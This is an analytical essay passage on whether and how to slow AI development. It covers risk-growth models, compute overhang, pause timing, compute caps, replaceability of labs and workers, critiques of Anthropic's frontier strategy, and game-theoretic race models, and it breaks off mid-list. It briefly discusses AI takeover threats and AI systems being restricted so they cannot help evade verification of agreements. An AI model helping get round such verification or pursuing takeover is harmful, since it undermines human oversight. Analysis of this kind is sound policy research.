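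The assumption that matters most for AI is that acceleration is balanced, meaning that it brings forward everything that affects the hazard, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of unbalanced acceleration, in which dangerous technology can be sped up but protective measures improve at a fixed pace. Enough acceleration then reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. A race to build AI looks more like this example than like balanced growth if research on controlling AI takes time that more funding can't shorten, and less like it if stronger models produce the safety research.

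Critics have also questioned whether governments would spend their wealth on safety. One commenter on an early draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich countries would pursue dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that developers might lock in the values of a transformative AI before anyone recognised the risk, leaving later generations unable to correct them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say that their model is no argument against strict regulation, because acceleration lowers risk in the model largely by bringing such regulation sooner.

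According to the *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version: it made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology itself. The hazard in the 2024 model does depend on technology, and its authors think the objection doesn't apply to it.

In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, especially permanently. It is much less relevant to whether to spend an extra year or two on one step in one field, when the step itself may carry most of the danger.

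### Would unused chips cancel the delay?

Chip factories keep running during a pause in training, so developers may have far more compute when it ends than when it began, and could make up the lost progress in a rush. Writers on AI call this unused capacity an *overhang*. The objection to pausing is that people would gain time now but have less of it later, when the systems are more dangerous and they need it most.

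*Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) explains how faster growth now might prevent a sudden jump later. The largest training runs are growing partly because companies are willing to spend more on them. Once companies reach the limit of what they can pay, growth has to come mostly from cheaper hardware, which is slower. Letting them reach that limit early would leave less room for a sudden jump, whereas a restriction now would leave the money available for one later. Gloor counts this as a reason against restrictions but still favours immediate action.

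AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that developers would probably not catch up completely after a pause, because impressive AI systems attract researchers who speed up further progress, and a pause interrupts this cycle. It also asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two quiet years followed by a jump. People have more reason to prefer steady progress if they expect to learn mainly from using each new model than if they expect to learn mainly from research on today's models.

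A rush also shortens the time developers spend at each dangerous level, an advantage the objection leaves out. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting is fairly safe with the first models, and the extra compute later lets developers move quickly through the levels where state risk is high. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The result assumes that the danger of a step does not depend on how fast developers take it, and people who worry about overhang reject that assumption. If ζ is well above 1, the harm from the rush could outweigh the benefit of the pause.

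A rule that stays in force after the pause can prevent the rush. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year a company has four times as much. It can then follow its original schedule, a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest can serve customers or go to safety research. This makes the overhang useful, provided that someone can stop the company from moving those chips back to capability research.

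That may be hard once AI can do AI research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an agreement that slows AI down but leaves large numbers of chips in place. A country that broke the agreement might make enormous AI progress within days, before others could detect it and respond. The paper suggests restricting AI systems worldwide so that they can't help anyone look for ways around the verification. An overhang is therefore a smaller problem for a short pause with good monitoring than for a long agreement that everyone must trust.

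### Is a month worth more early or late?

If AI can be delayed only for a limited time, people also have to decide when to use that delay. One argument for using it later is that today's models may be the wrong ones to study, because it is often hard to tell whether a result about a weak model will hold for a much stronger one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument, though it opposes racing. Stronger models may also do safety research themselves, as Carlsmith hopes, so slowing AI down could delay part of the safety work too.

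The case for an early delay is that more of the danger still lies ahead. Gan calculates the safety value of a short delay as m × A − w per month, where m is the safety knowledge a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

In the running example, knowledge grows by 0.4 a year, so m is about 0.033 a month, and exposure is 0.02 a year, so w is about 0.0017 a month. At the start, when A is 0.223, a month's delay removes about 0.0058 of hazard. Suppose that later half the hazard has passed and the danger of standing still has quadrupled. A month's delay would then add about 0.003. If stronger models had also tripled the pace of safety research by then, the delay would remove about 0.0045, which is still less than at the start.

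Gan's scenario gives the same ranking unless two assumptions change together. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three of its 18 months, and with safety research at its usual level, a month's delay stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn about early models no longer applies to the final ones, the best start moves only to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, and the pause lowers the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an early pause.

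The post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't give people the most time in the critical ranges of capability. It recommends adjusting limits on research compute as AI advances, and taxing deployment above certain levels of capability. This is compatible with Gan's results if the limits take effect before those ranges begin. But the right month to slow down can't be calculated in practice, as it can in a model. A developer that waits for the most informative moment to slow down may recognise that moment only after it has passed, while one that slows down too early mostly loses some learning.

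### What a cap on research compute would buy

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which Larsen and Dean published for the AI Futures Project in November 2026, proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. The companies would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean's example company devotes 64% of its compute to capability research and 4% to other research. They count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capability research, so that companies can't simply relabel it as safety work.

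Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use that term for a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next. They call the figure a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* shows how a cut in compute turns into delay. It assumes that a company cuts the compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs tenfold, and that the total stays frozen afterwards. Progress at first slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because the company keeps its best model and goes on improving its software, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The overall slowdown works out as

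N = (r · 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where r is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly software becomes harder to improve. If r were 4 and β were 1, for example, N would be √40, or about 6.3. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's own model give a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

A 15% cap would cause a much shorter delay than this because it limits only capability research's share of compute, while total compute keeps growing. For the example company, going from 64% to 15% cuts capability research's compute roughly fourfold. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, capability research will be back to its original amount of compute in about 13 months. This rough estimate is not Larsen and Dean's calculation, but it suggests why even a drastic cap might delay an intelligence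 explosion by only about a year.

Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to establish something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

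## If someone else would do the work, what difference does one actor make?

A cap on research compute slows every company it covers. If one company stops on its own, or one engineer resigns, others may do the missing work. Many people in AI conclude that refusing would change nothing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If I don't do this work, someone else will.
2. AI will then arrive just as soon and be just as dangerous.
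3. Whether an act is wrong depends only on the difference it makes.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do the work.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway needs evidence about both speed and safety, because a substitute may be slower or less careful. It also needs the moral claim that only the difference an action makes counts, which many philosophers reject. Rivals may change their own plans when one actor withdraws, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if they only take over some of the missing work.

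### How much time one laboratory saves

The arithmetic is the same as for the five teams of inventors. Suppose five laboratories are trying to build advanced AI, and each succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year. Their combined rate is 0.25 a year, so the average wait for the first success is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 years. If one laboratory leaves and nobody takes over its work, the average wait is 5 years.

The *replacement fraction* is the share of an actor's contribution that others would supply if the actor withdrew. If others replace half the missing laboratory's work, the combined rate is 0.225 and the wait is about 4.4 years. If they replace all of it, the wait stays at 4 years. The laboratory's counterfactual impact on the date is therefore between zero and one year.

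This calculation assumes that each laboratory has an independent chance of succeeding in any month, but AI research is partly cumulative. If all five instead contribute to one shared path, the effect of losing one can be estimated by assuming that the path takes 4 years and that the speed of progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to inputs, so a 1% cut in money, staff and chips slows progress by about 0.5%. Losing 20% of the inputs then reduces the speed to √0.8, or 89%, and the path takes 4 ÷ 0.89 = 4.5 years. The delay is about six months, or about two and a half months if the other laboratories replace half of the loss.

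The elasticity is also an assumption. The simulations of a tenfold cut in compute found a roughly sixfold slowdown, which implies an elasticity closer to 0.8. At that value, losing a fifth of the inputs would cause a delay of about nine months, though the simulations describe a single company.

Nobody has measured the replacement fraction for a frontier developer. It is probably high for chips, because rivals would buy most of those a departing company no longer wanted, and fairly high for staff, who could go to work for those rivals. It may be lower for money, if some investors believe in that company in particular. It may also be lower for unpublished ideas that others would need time to find.

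In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He reasons that powerful AI comes from a very simple recipe of data and computation. In the example of the five separate laboratories, a replacement fraction of 90% would be consistent with his claim, since the departure would then delay AI by only a month.

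Amodei says that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. But he proposes to hold those countries back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. If that can work, authoritarian countries would make up for only part of the progress the democracies gave up.

### Why winning is worth more to the winner than to the public

Economists studied similar races for patents long before AI. Yoram Barzel argued in 1968 that competitors racing to be first innovate too early, because anyone who waits for a better moment loses the prize to a rival. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, firms have constant success rates like those of the five laboratories. Each firm ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances, so together they spend more than is best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz similarly compared private and social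 rewards in 1980.

To illustrate the gap between the private and public rewards with invented numbers, suppose the winner collects a prize of 100 and the public gains 10 for every year sooner the invention comes. A fifth laboratory that joins the race has a 20% chance of winning, so its expected prize is 20. That money comes from its four rivals, whose chances fall from 25% to 20% each. The newcomer's expected prize is the same whether or not others would have done its work, but the public gains 10 if nobody else would have done it, 4.4 if others would have done half of it, and nothing if they would have done it all.

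If others would make an invention anyway, one more competitor only gets it to the public sooner. This holds even when the public gains far more from the invention than the inventor can charge for it, which is a standard reason to think that markets do too little research. If the invention is dangerous and people could have used the extra time to make it safer, speeding it up may do harm. A company that wants to justify joining the race as good for the public therefore has to show that its presence changes what kind of AI wins.

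### When a careful laboratory should join

Suppose one of the five laboratories is more careful than the rest. If it wins, the probability of catastrophe is 15%, compared with the assumed 20% if a rival wins. It has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 20% = 19%, one percentage point lower than it would be without the careful laboratory.

It also brings the date forward. If its rivals would otherwise have replaced half of its work, AI arrives 0.44 years sooner, and society loses whatever safety it would have gained in that time. Joining lowers the risk overall only if a year's delay is worth less than 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.25 percentage points. On the same assumed figures, other replacement fractions give these thresholds:

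| Share of its work that rivals would replace | Average wait without it | Time by which it brings AI forward | Joining lowers risk if a year's delay is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 12 months | 1 point |
| 50% | 4.44 years | 5 months | 2.25 points |
| 80% | 4.17 years | 2 months | 6 points |
| 90% | 4.08 years | 1 month | 12 points |
| All | 4 years | None | Any amount |

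In the earlier example, a year of delay lowered the assumed probability of catastrophe by 4.4 points when safety research went well. If half a year of delay lowers it by about half as much, the careful laboratory reduces the risk by joining only if rivals would otherwise replace more than about 73% of its work. If they would replace just half, the laboratory would have to be much safer than its rivals to justify joining, with a risk of about 10% against their 20%. When safety research achieves nothing, waiting only adds danger, and joining lowers the risk however much of the laboratory's work rivals would replace.

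A careful company that stayed small to limit the damage would also lower its chance of winning, because its chance of winning and its effect on the date both come from the same work. Suppose it worked at a fifth of its rivals' rate, 0.01 a year instead of 0.05. Its chance of winning would fall to just under 5%, and it would lower the risk by only about a quarter of a point. The threshold would fall only slightly, from 2.25 points to 2.05, because the company would also bring AI forward by less.

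The case is much stronger if rivals adopt the careful laboratory's safety research. If its discoveries cut its rivals' risk from 20% to 19%, the overall risk falls to 18.2%. The benefit is 1.8 points instead of 1, even though the laboratory still loses the race four times out of five. If half its work were replaceable, joining would lower the risk as long as a year's delay were worth less than about 4 points.

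These figures also assume that only the winner's system matters. If every laboratory releases a dangerous system, a careful newcomer is one more source of danger. Suppose the assumed 20% risk comes from five laboratories, each contributing a fifth of the cumulative hazard of 0.223. With four laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 16.3%, and adding the careful one raises it to 19%. The newcomer would then reduce the risk only if its rivals would otherwise have done more than about 73% of its work, the same threshold as before.

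### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

The best-known company to use this argument is Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded in 2021. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with only less careful ones. But even if powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic could make it arrive several months sooner, so whether the bet is good depends partly on the replacement fraction.

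Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had given a fuller case. The company expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other while a person judges, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. And if large models are dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic doesn't have to win the race for this argument to work, but it does need access to frontier models, and other developers need to use what it learns.

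Anthropic recognised that this approach could speed AI up, and described the choice as a "difficult trade-off". It generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the public state of the art had come closer to the model's capabilities. Both measures could reduce how much Anthropic sped AI up, but neither could remove the pressure a new competitor puts on the others.

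How much safer a careful developer can be also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three possibilities. If it is easy, careless rivals will probably manage it too, and less depends on who wins. If it is difficult but possible, careful work can make a large difference. If it is impossible, a careful company that builds the system cannot prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic said its role would then be to gather evidence and warn others. In that case, the benefit of joining has to come from persuading everyone to stop.

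Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reaches a similar view from outside Anthropic. He thinks the company is great if the problems are hard but its methods can handle them, and that otherwise "things look rather grim for everyone". He adds that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

The same distinction matters for a statement about Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included two Nobel laureates, and that both supporters and opponents of faster AI progress backed it. They accused Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments, including a promise to pause, which it dropped in February. Even if Anthropic is not safe, it might still improve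 the odds, as the careful laboratory in the example does despite a 15% risk of catastrophe. But it loses that justification if it has given up the practices that made it safer than its rivals. If the gap in the example were 2 points instead of 5, the laboratory would lower the risk by only 0.4 points. With half its work replaceable, joining would then raise the risk whenever a year's delay was worth more than 0.9 points.

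Competition gives a company reasons to let the gap shrink. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a critical note on the founding case, objects that the company never discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would face strong ones to accelerate. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety research. More recently, The Week's *Anthropic* quoted the columnist Parmy Olson, who wonders whether Anthropic will sacrifice safety for quarterly sales growth now that it has shareholders to satisfy. She points to Facebook, which kept talking about its mission after its own share sale while finding harmful new ways to hold users' attention.

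Some critics think the founding argument weakens the company's caution. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains why he quit Anthropic after nearly two years as a researcher. He accepts that its leaders and employees are altruistic. But people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

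This is one former employee's account, though its first two stages are consistent with the company's own 2023 statement. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says that Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important safety research and with advancing the debate on regulation. But he thinks its frontier work has accelerated the race and may have pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. If rivals work harder because a careful laboratory has joined, that laboratory speeds up AI by more than its own research does, and every threshold in the table is too favorable to it.

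Other evidence is more favourable to the company. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical post, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success gives it influence over policy. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models plainly better behaved than OpenAI's. But on CA23's reading, the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, and that lead will probably be less than a month. In the running example, where each month of research initially removes slightly under 0.006 of hazard, a month's lead would provide only about half a percentage point of a five-point advantage. The rest would have to come from better methods or more productive researchers.

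Amodei calls the hoped-for influence on competitors a "race to the top", in which safety methods spread from the leading developers to the rest. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh thinks the strategy has failed because Anthropic has alienated the people it hoped to influence. Neither he nor CA23 measures how much competitors have changed. In the example, though, cutting the four rivals' risk by 1.25 points each does as much good as the careful laboratory's own chance of winning, so evidence about influence matters as much as evidence about who is ahead.

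A careful company that leaves the frontier also changes who remains there. Grace summarises an objection by the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that if people worried about AI safety slowed AI progress, they would mostly slow the United States, and the future would depend on the competence of people elsewhere. Careful people therefore have good reason to consider what happens when they leave, but every company can use this argument to justify staying, and they cannot all be more careful than the others.

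### Acts that make no difference on their own

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover defended the view that only consequences matter, and accepted that an act is therefore not wrong if it truly makes no difference. He admitted that anyone who holds this view will find "if I don't do it, someone else will" very hard to dispute. His main reply is that people are often mistaken when they say that their acts make no difference.

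One mistake is what he calls a size illusion. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, describes a donor who cannot end a famine and concludes that a donation would achieve nothing, although it might save someone's life. People can dismiss small changes in probability in the same way. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, changing its probability by a tenth of a percentage point changes the expected number of deaths by eight million.

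Glover's best-known example concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans, when a hundred bandits arrive. If each bandit takes one plate, each has plainly taken a villager's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice one missing bean, yet all the villagers go hungry, and each bandit has again taken a hundred beans. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, equal here to one lunch. By the same reasoning, if 5,000 engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each engineer is responsible for about an hour and three-quarters of the speedup.

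Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause harm, although no one person's action seems to make a difference. His solution uses expected value. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, but that order is for 25 chickens, so each chicken bought leads on average to the order of one more. Resignations might work in the same way. Most would not delay a training run, but one that left a team without a person it needed might delay the run by weeks.

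Neither argument helps if one bandit stays at home and someone else immediately takes his place and steals the same beans, because the villagers lose their lunch anyway. Glover suggests looking for side effects. Some grow in a spiral, as when a political party loses votes because people have seen it losing and think it has no chance. He also thought "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Zarkesh's departure alone probably did little to slow Anthropic, but his letter may influence colleagues who are deciding whether to stay.

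Glover was less impressed by the question "what if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. Nobody would build advanced AI if everyone refused to, but the race would continue, with staff distributed differently among developers, if everyone worked for whichever developer they thought most careful. He also considered the danger that people who accept the "no difference" argument will use it to excuse terrible acts that do make a difference. An AI company has the same temptation when it estimates its own replacement fraction.

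Derek Parfit rejected the idea that people should consider only the effects of their own acts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because more than one cause is enough to produce the outcome. Neither shooter made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

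In a race between laboratories, unlike in the shooting, there is usually some gap, however small, between when the winner finishes and when the others would have. But Parfit's point still applies when that gap is close to zero. Five companies that could each replace the others may together cause a catastrophe that none of them could have prevented by withdrawing alone.

His view explains why the group should stop, and why its members might share the blame if it doesn't. It is less useful to a company that knows the other four will continue. That company may have good reason to seek an agreement with them, since an agreement could change what the group does.

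### Dividing responsibility among several actors

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide a group's effect among its members. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of the amounts they would add over every possible order of joining.

Suppose any one of the five laboratories would create the assumed 20% chance of catastrophe on its own, and additional laboratories would not increase it. In any order of joining, the first laboratory adds 20 percentage points and the others add nothing. Each laboratory is first in a fifth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 4 percentage points. But its counterfactual impact is zero, because the other four would create the same risk without it.

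Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the actual benefit. If an agreement would lower the probability by 10 points, but only if two companies both sign it, then each company's counterfactual impact is 10 points, because the whole reduction would be lost without its signature. The two impacts add up to 20 points, twice the actual benefit. The companies' Shapley values are 5 points each. Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them useful for dividing credit, costs or blame.

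But a fair share of the credit is a poor guide to what one person should do when others' actions are fixed. In Parfit's example, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If she joins the rescue, she can claim a quarter of the credit, or 25 lives. If she goes elsewhere, the fifth person takes her place and the two rescues save 110 people instead of 100. She should go elsewhere, even though she could then claim credit for only ten lives.

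Someone could add the other ten people to a Shapley calculation and give her credit for them too, but her reason to leave is that 110 is more than 100. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher may achieve less by joining a celebrated project that would succeed anyway than by joining a smaller one that nobody else would do.

### Replaceability and careers

For someone choosing a job, the question is how the world would differ if the next applicant took it instead. The philosopher William MacAskill defended this comparison in 2014 and used it to question whether people who want to do good should always work for charities. If a charity would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the successful applicant adds only the difference between their work and the other person's. The same reasoning makes taking a job in a dangerous industry seem less harmful.

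But employers do not always hire a fixed number of people. They may hire an extra person when a good applicant becomes available, and an applicant who is turned down for one job usually takes another. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, at first emphasised the idea that workers are replaceable. It later said it had overstated this.

In a simple labour market, the replacement fraction is

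s / (s + d)

where s measures how strongly the number of willing workers rises with pay, and d how strongly employers cut hiring as pay rises. When a worker leaves the field, pay for the others rises slightly, which attracts some new workers and makes employers hire fewer. If s is 2 and d is 0.5, others replace 80% of the lost worker. If s is 0.5 and d is 2, they replace only 20%. These are invented values, but the formula shows why people with rare skills tend to be harder to replace, since higher pay cannot quickly produce more of them.

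Where a replacement comes from also matters. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) compares the AI field to a world in which oil companies and environmental groups belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. People who build more capable AI and people who try to make it safe often know each other and can move between the two kinds of work.

Suppose a researcher turns down a capabilities job, others replace 80% of the work she would have done, and a quarter of that replacement comes from people who would otherwise have done safety research. Compared with her taking the job, capabilities research and safety research each lose 0.2 of a researcher. If she then does safety work that nobody else would have done, safety research has a net gain of 0.8 of a researcher. If she leaves AI instead, safety research still has a net loss of 0.2.

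## Why do developers race when each would prefer a slower pace?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good for society. Dario Amodei said he would like this too and that the world would be better off for it. On another panel, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Neither man offered to slow down alone. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said a pause would need international collaboration, and Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

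In the World Economic Forum's transcript of their joint session, Amodei also warns of the danger "if we're all racing" too fast for guardrails. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he and more than 1,200 other employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

A chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown that depends on something unlikely, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. Even if the executives sincerely prefer a slower pace, their companies could still race. The replacement fraction leaves out how developers change their speed and precautions in response to each other, which a few mathematical models describe.

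### How competition wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

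A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing with e and µ both set to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. If the other team then does the same, each again wins half the time, but a tenth of the wins end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.45, down from the original 0.5, but a team that returned to full precautions alone would get only 0.405.

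The same reasoning leads both teams to keep cutting safety until each reaches 0.5. If one team then cut further, to 0.4, its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238, and if it went back up to 0.6, its payoff would fall to 0.243. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its safety level alone. Each team has the same chance of winning as when both were careful, but its payoff has halved and the probability of disaster is now 50%.

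The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is ε/n, because a team suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = µ / (e × n)

or s is 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The more teams there are, the less likely each is to win, so each has less to lose by being careless. Greater enmity makes winning more valuable. A larger µ makes teams safer, because differences in capability then decide most races and a team gains little by skimping.

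### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. For a few choices of n, e and µ, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
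| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose otherwise. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third.

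If both teams know both capabilities, the size of the lead matters instead. With enmity at 1, the losing team gets nothing, so a team that is behind would drop every precaution for a chance to win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows neither capability can't tell whether it is behind or how close its rival is, so it doesn't have these reasons to cut safety.

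When the teams care less about who wins, as in the third row, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

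With µ set to 1.6 and e to 1, the model gives the running example's assumed 20% chance of catastrophe for two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Either adding a third team or letting the two teams learn their own capabilities would raise the risk to 47%. If the two teams halved their enmity and still knew nothing about capabilities, the risk would fall to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. A merger would also reduce the number of teams.

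These percentages show the direction of each effect much better than its size. The model has a sharp threshold at which precautions become complete, and no real developer can eliminate risk by choosing s = 1. Its teams also choose their precautions once, all at the same time, so they cannot become more careful in response to a rival doing so, which is what Hassabis and Amodei say they would want to do.

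### Why firms that can see each other eventually stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk, a step risk in Bostrom's terms, disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

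A firm in this model compares the growth rate of its profits if it continues with the hazard rate of continuing. While the growth rate is higher, a firm whose rival has stopped will carry on and enjoy the lead, so stopping first gives the lead away. But the hazard rate eventually catches up. From then on, a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too, so neither firm has a reason to continue the race past this point.

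A ceiling on the hazard that firms will tolerate does not make them safe, as one of their examples shows. Progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging the prize it competes for. When the firms are level, it adds another 0.5 by taking business from the rival. Each firm will therefore tolerate a hazard of up to 0.8. But one firm's gain in business is the other's loss, so for the two together progress is worth only 0.3. If they could commit to a common limit, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3.

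In this example the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. Stopping at 0.3 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.25, or a 22% probability of disaster, while stopping at the ceiling gives 1.5, or 78%. Some equilibria stop before the ceiling, but none brings the probability below about 44%. The parameters are illustrative, and other choices would narrow the gap between these probabilities. But the example shows how two executives can sincerely prefer a slower pace and still accept more than three times the risk they would have chosen together, because each developer, as in a patent race, ignores the harm its progress does to the other.

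The ceiling depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that a firm that stops cannot resume. Firms that have paused usually can, and Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could sustain a race beyond the ceiling or support an earlier stop. The second is that the danger ends once everyone stops, but it may persist, as a state risk does. A firm then compares the growth in its profits with the hazard that further progress would add. A danger that is severe but no longer growing would not stop the race. It could even prolong it, because a firm that already expects a disaster has less future profit to protect.

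### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops racing hopes its rival will follow, but the rival must first notice that it has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is a constant 1 per period, so one period of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. If both firms stop at once, each gets a payoff worth 10 periods of its current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 periods' worth. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets only 0.74, because the rival takes its business and the danger continues.

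Racing forever can therefore be an equilibrium even though stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. In the example, this happens only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so both may keep racing for a while, though faster news shortens this delay.

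If each period is a year, the lag is 15 years, far longer than a large AI company could hide that it had stopped training new models. Slow news about rivals is therefore a poor explanation on its own for a race this dangerous, and distrust is a better one.

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. In the same example, with news taking two periods on average, there are three zones:

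- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race. A stop would probably go unanswered, so neither firm makes one.
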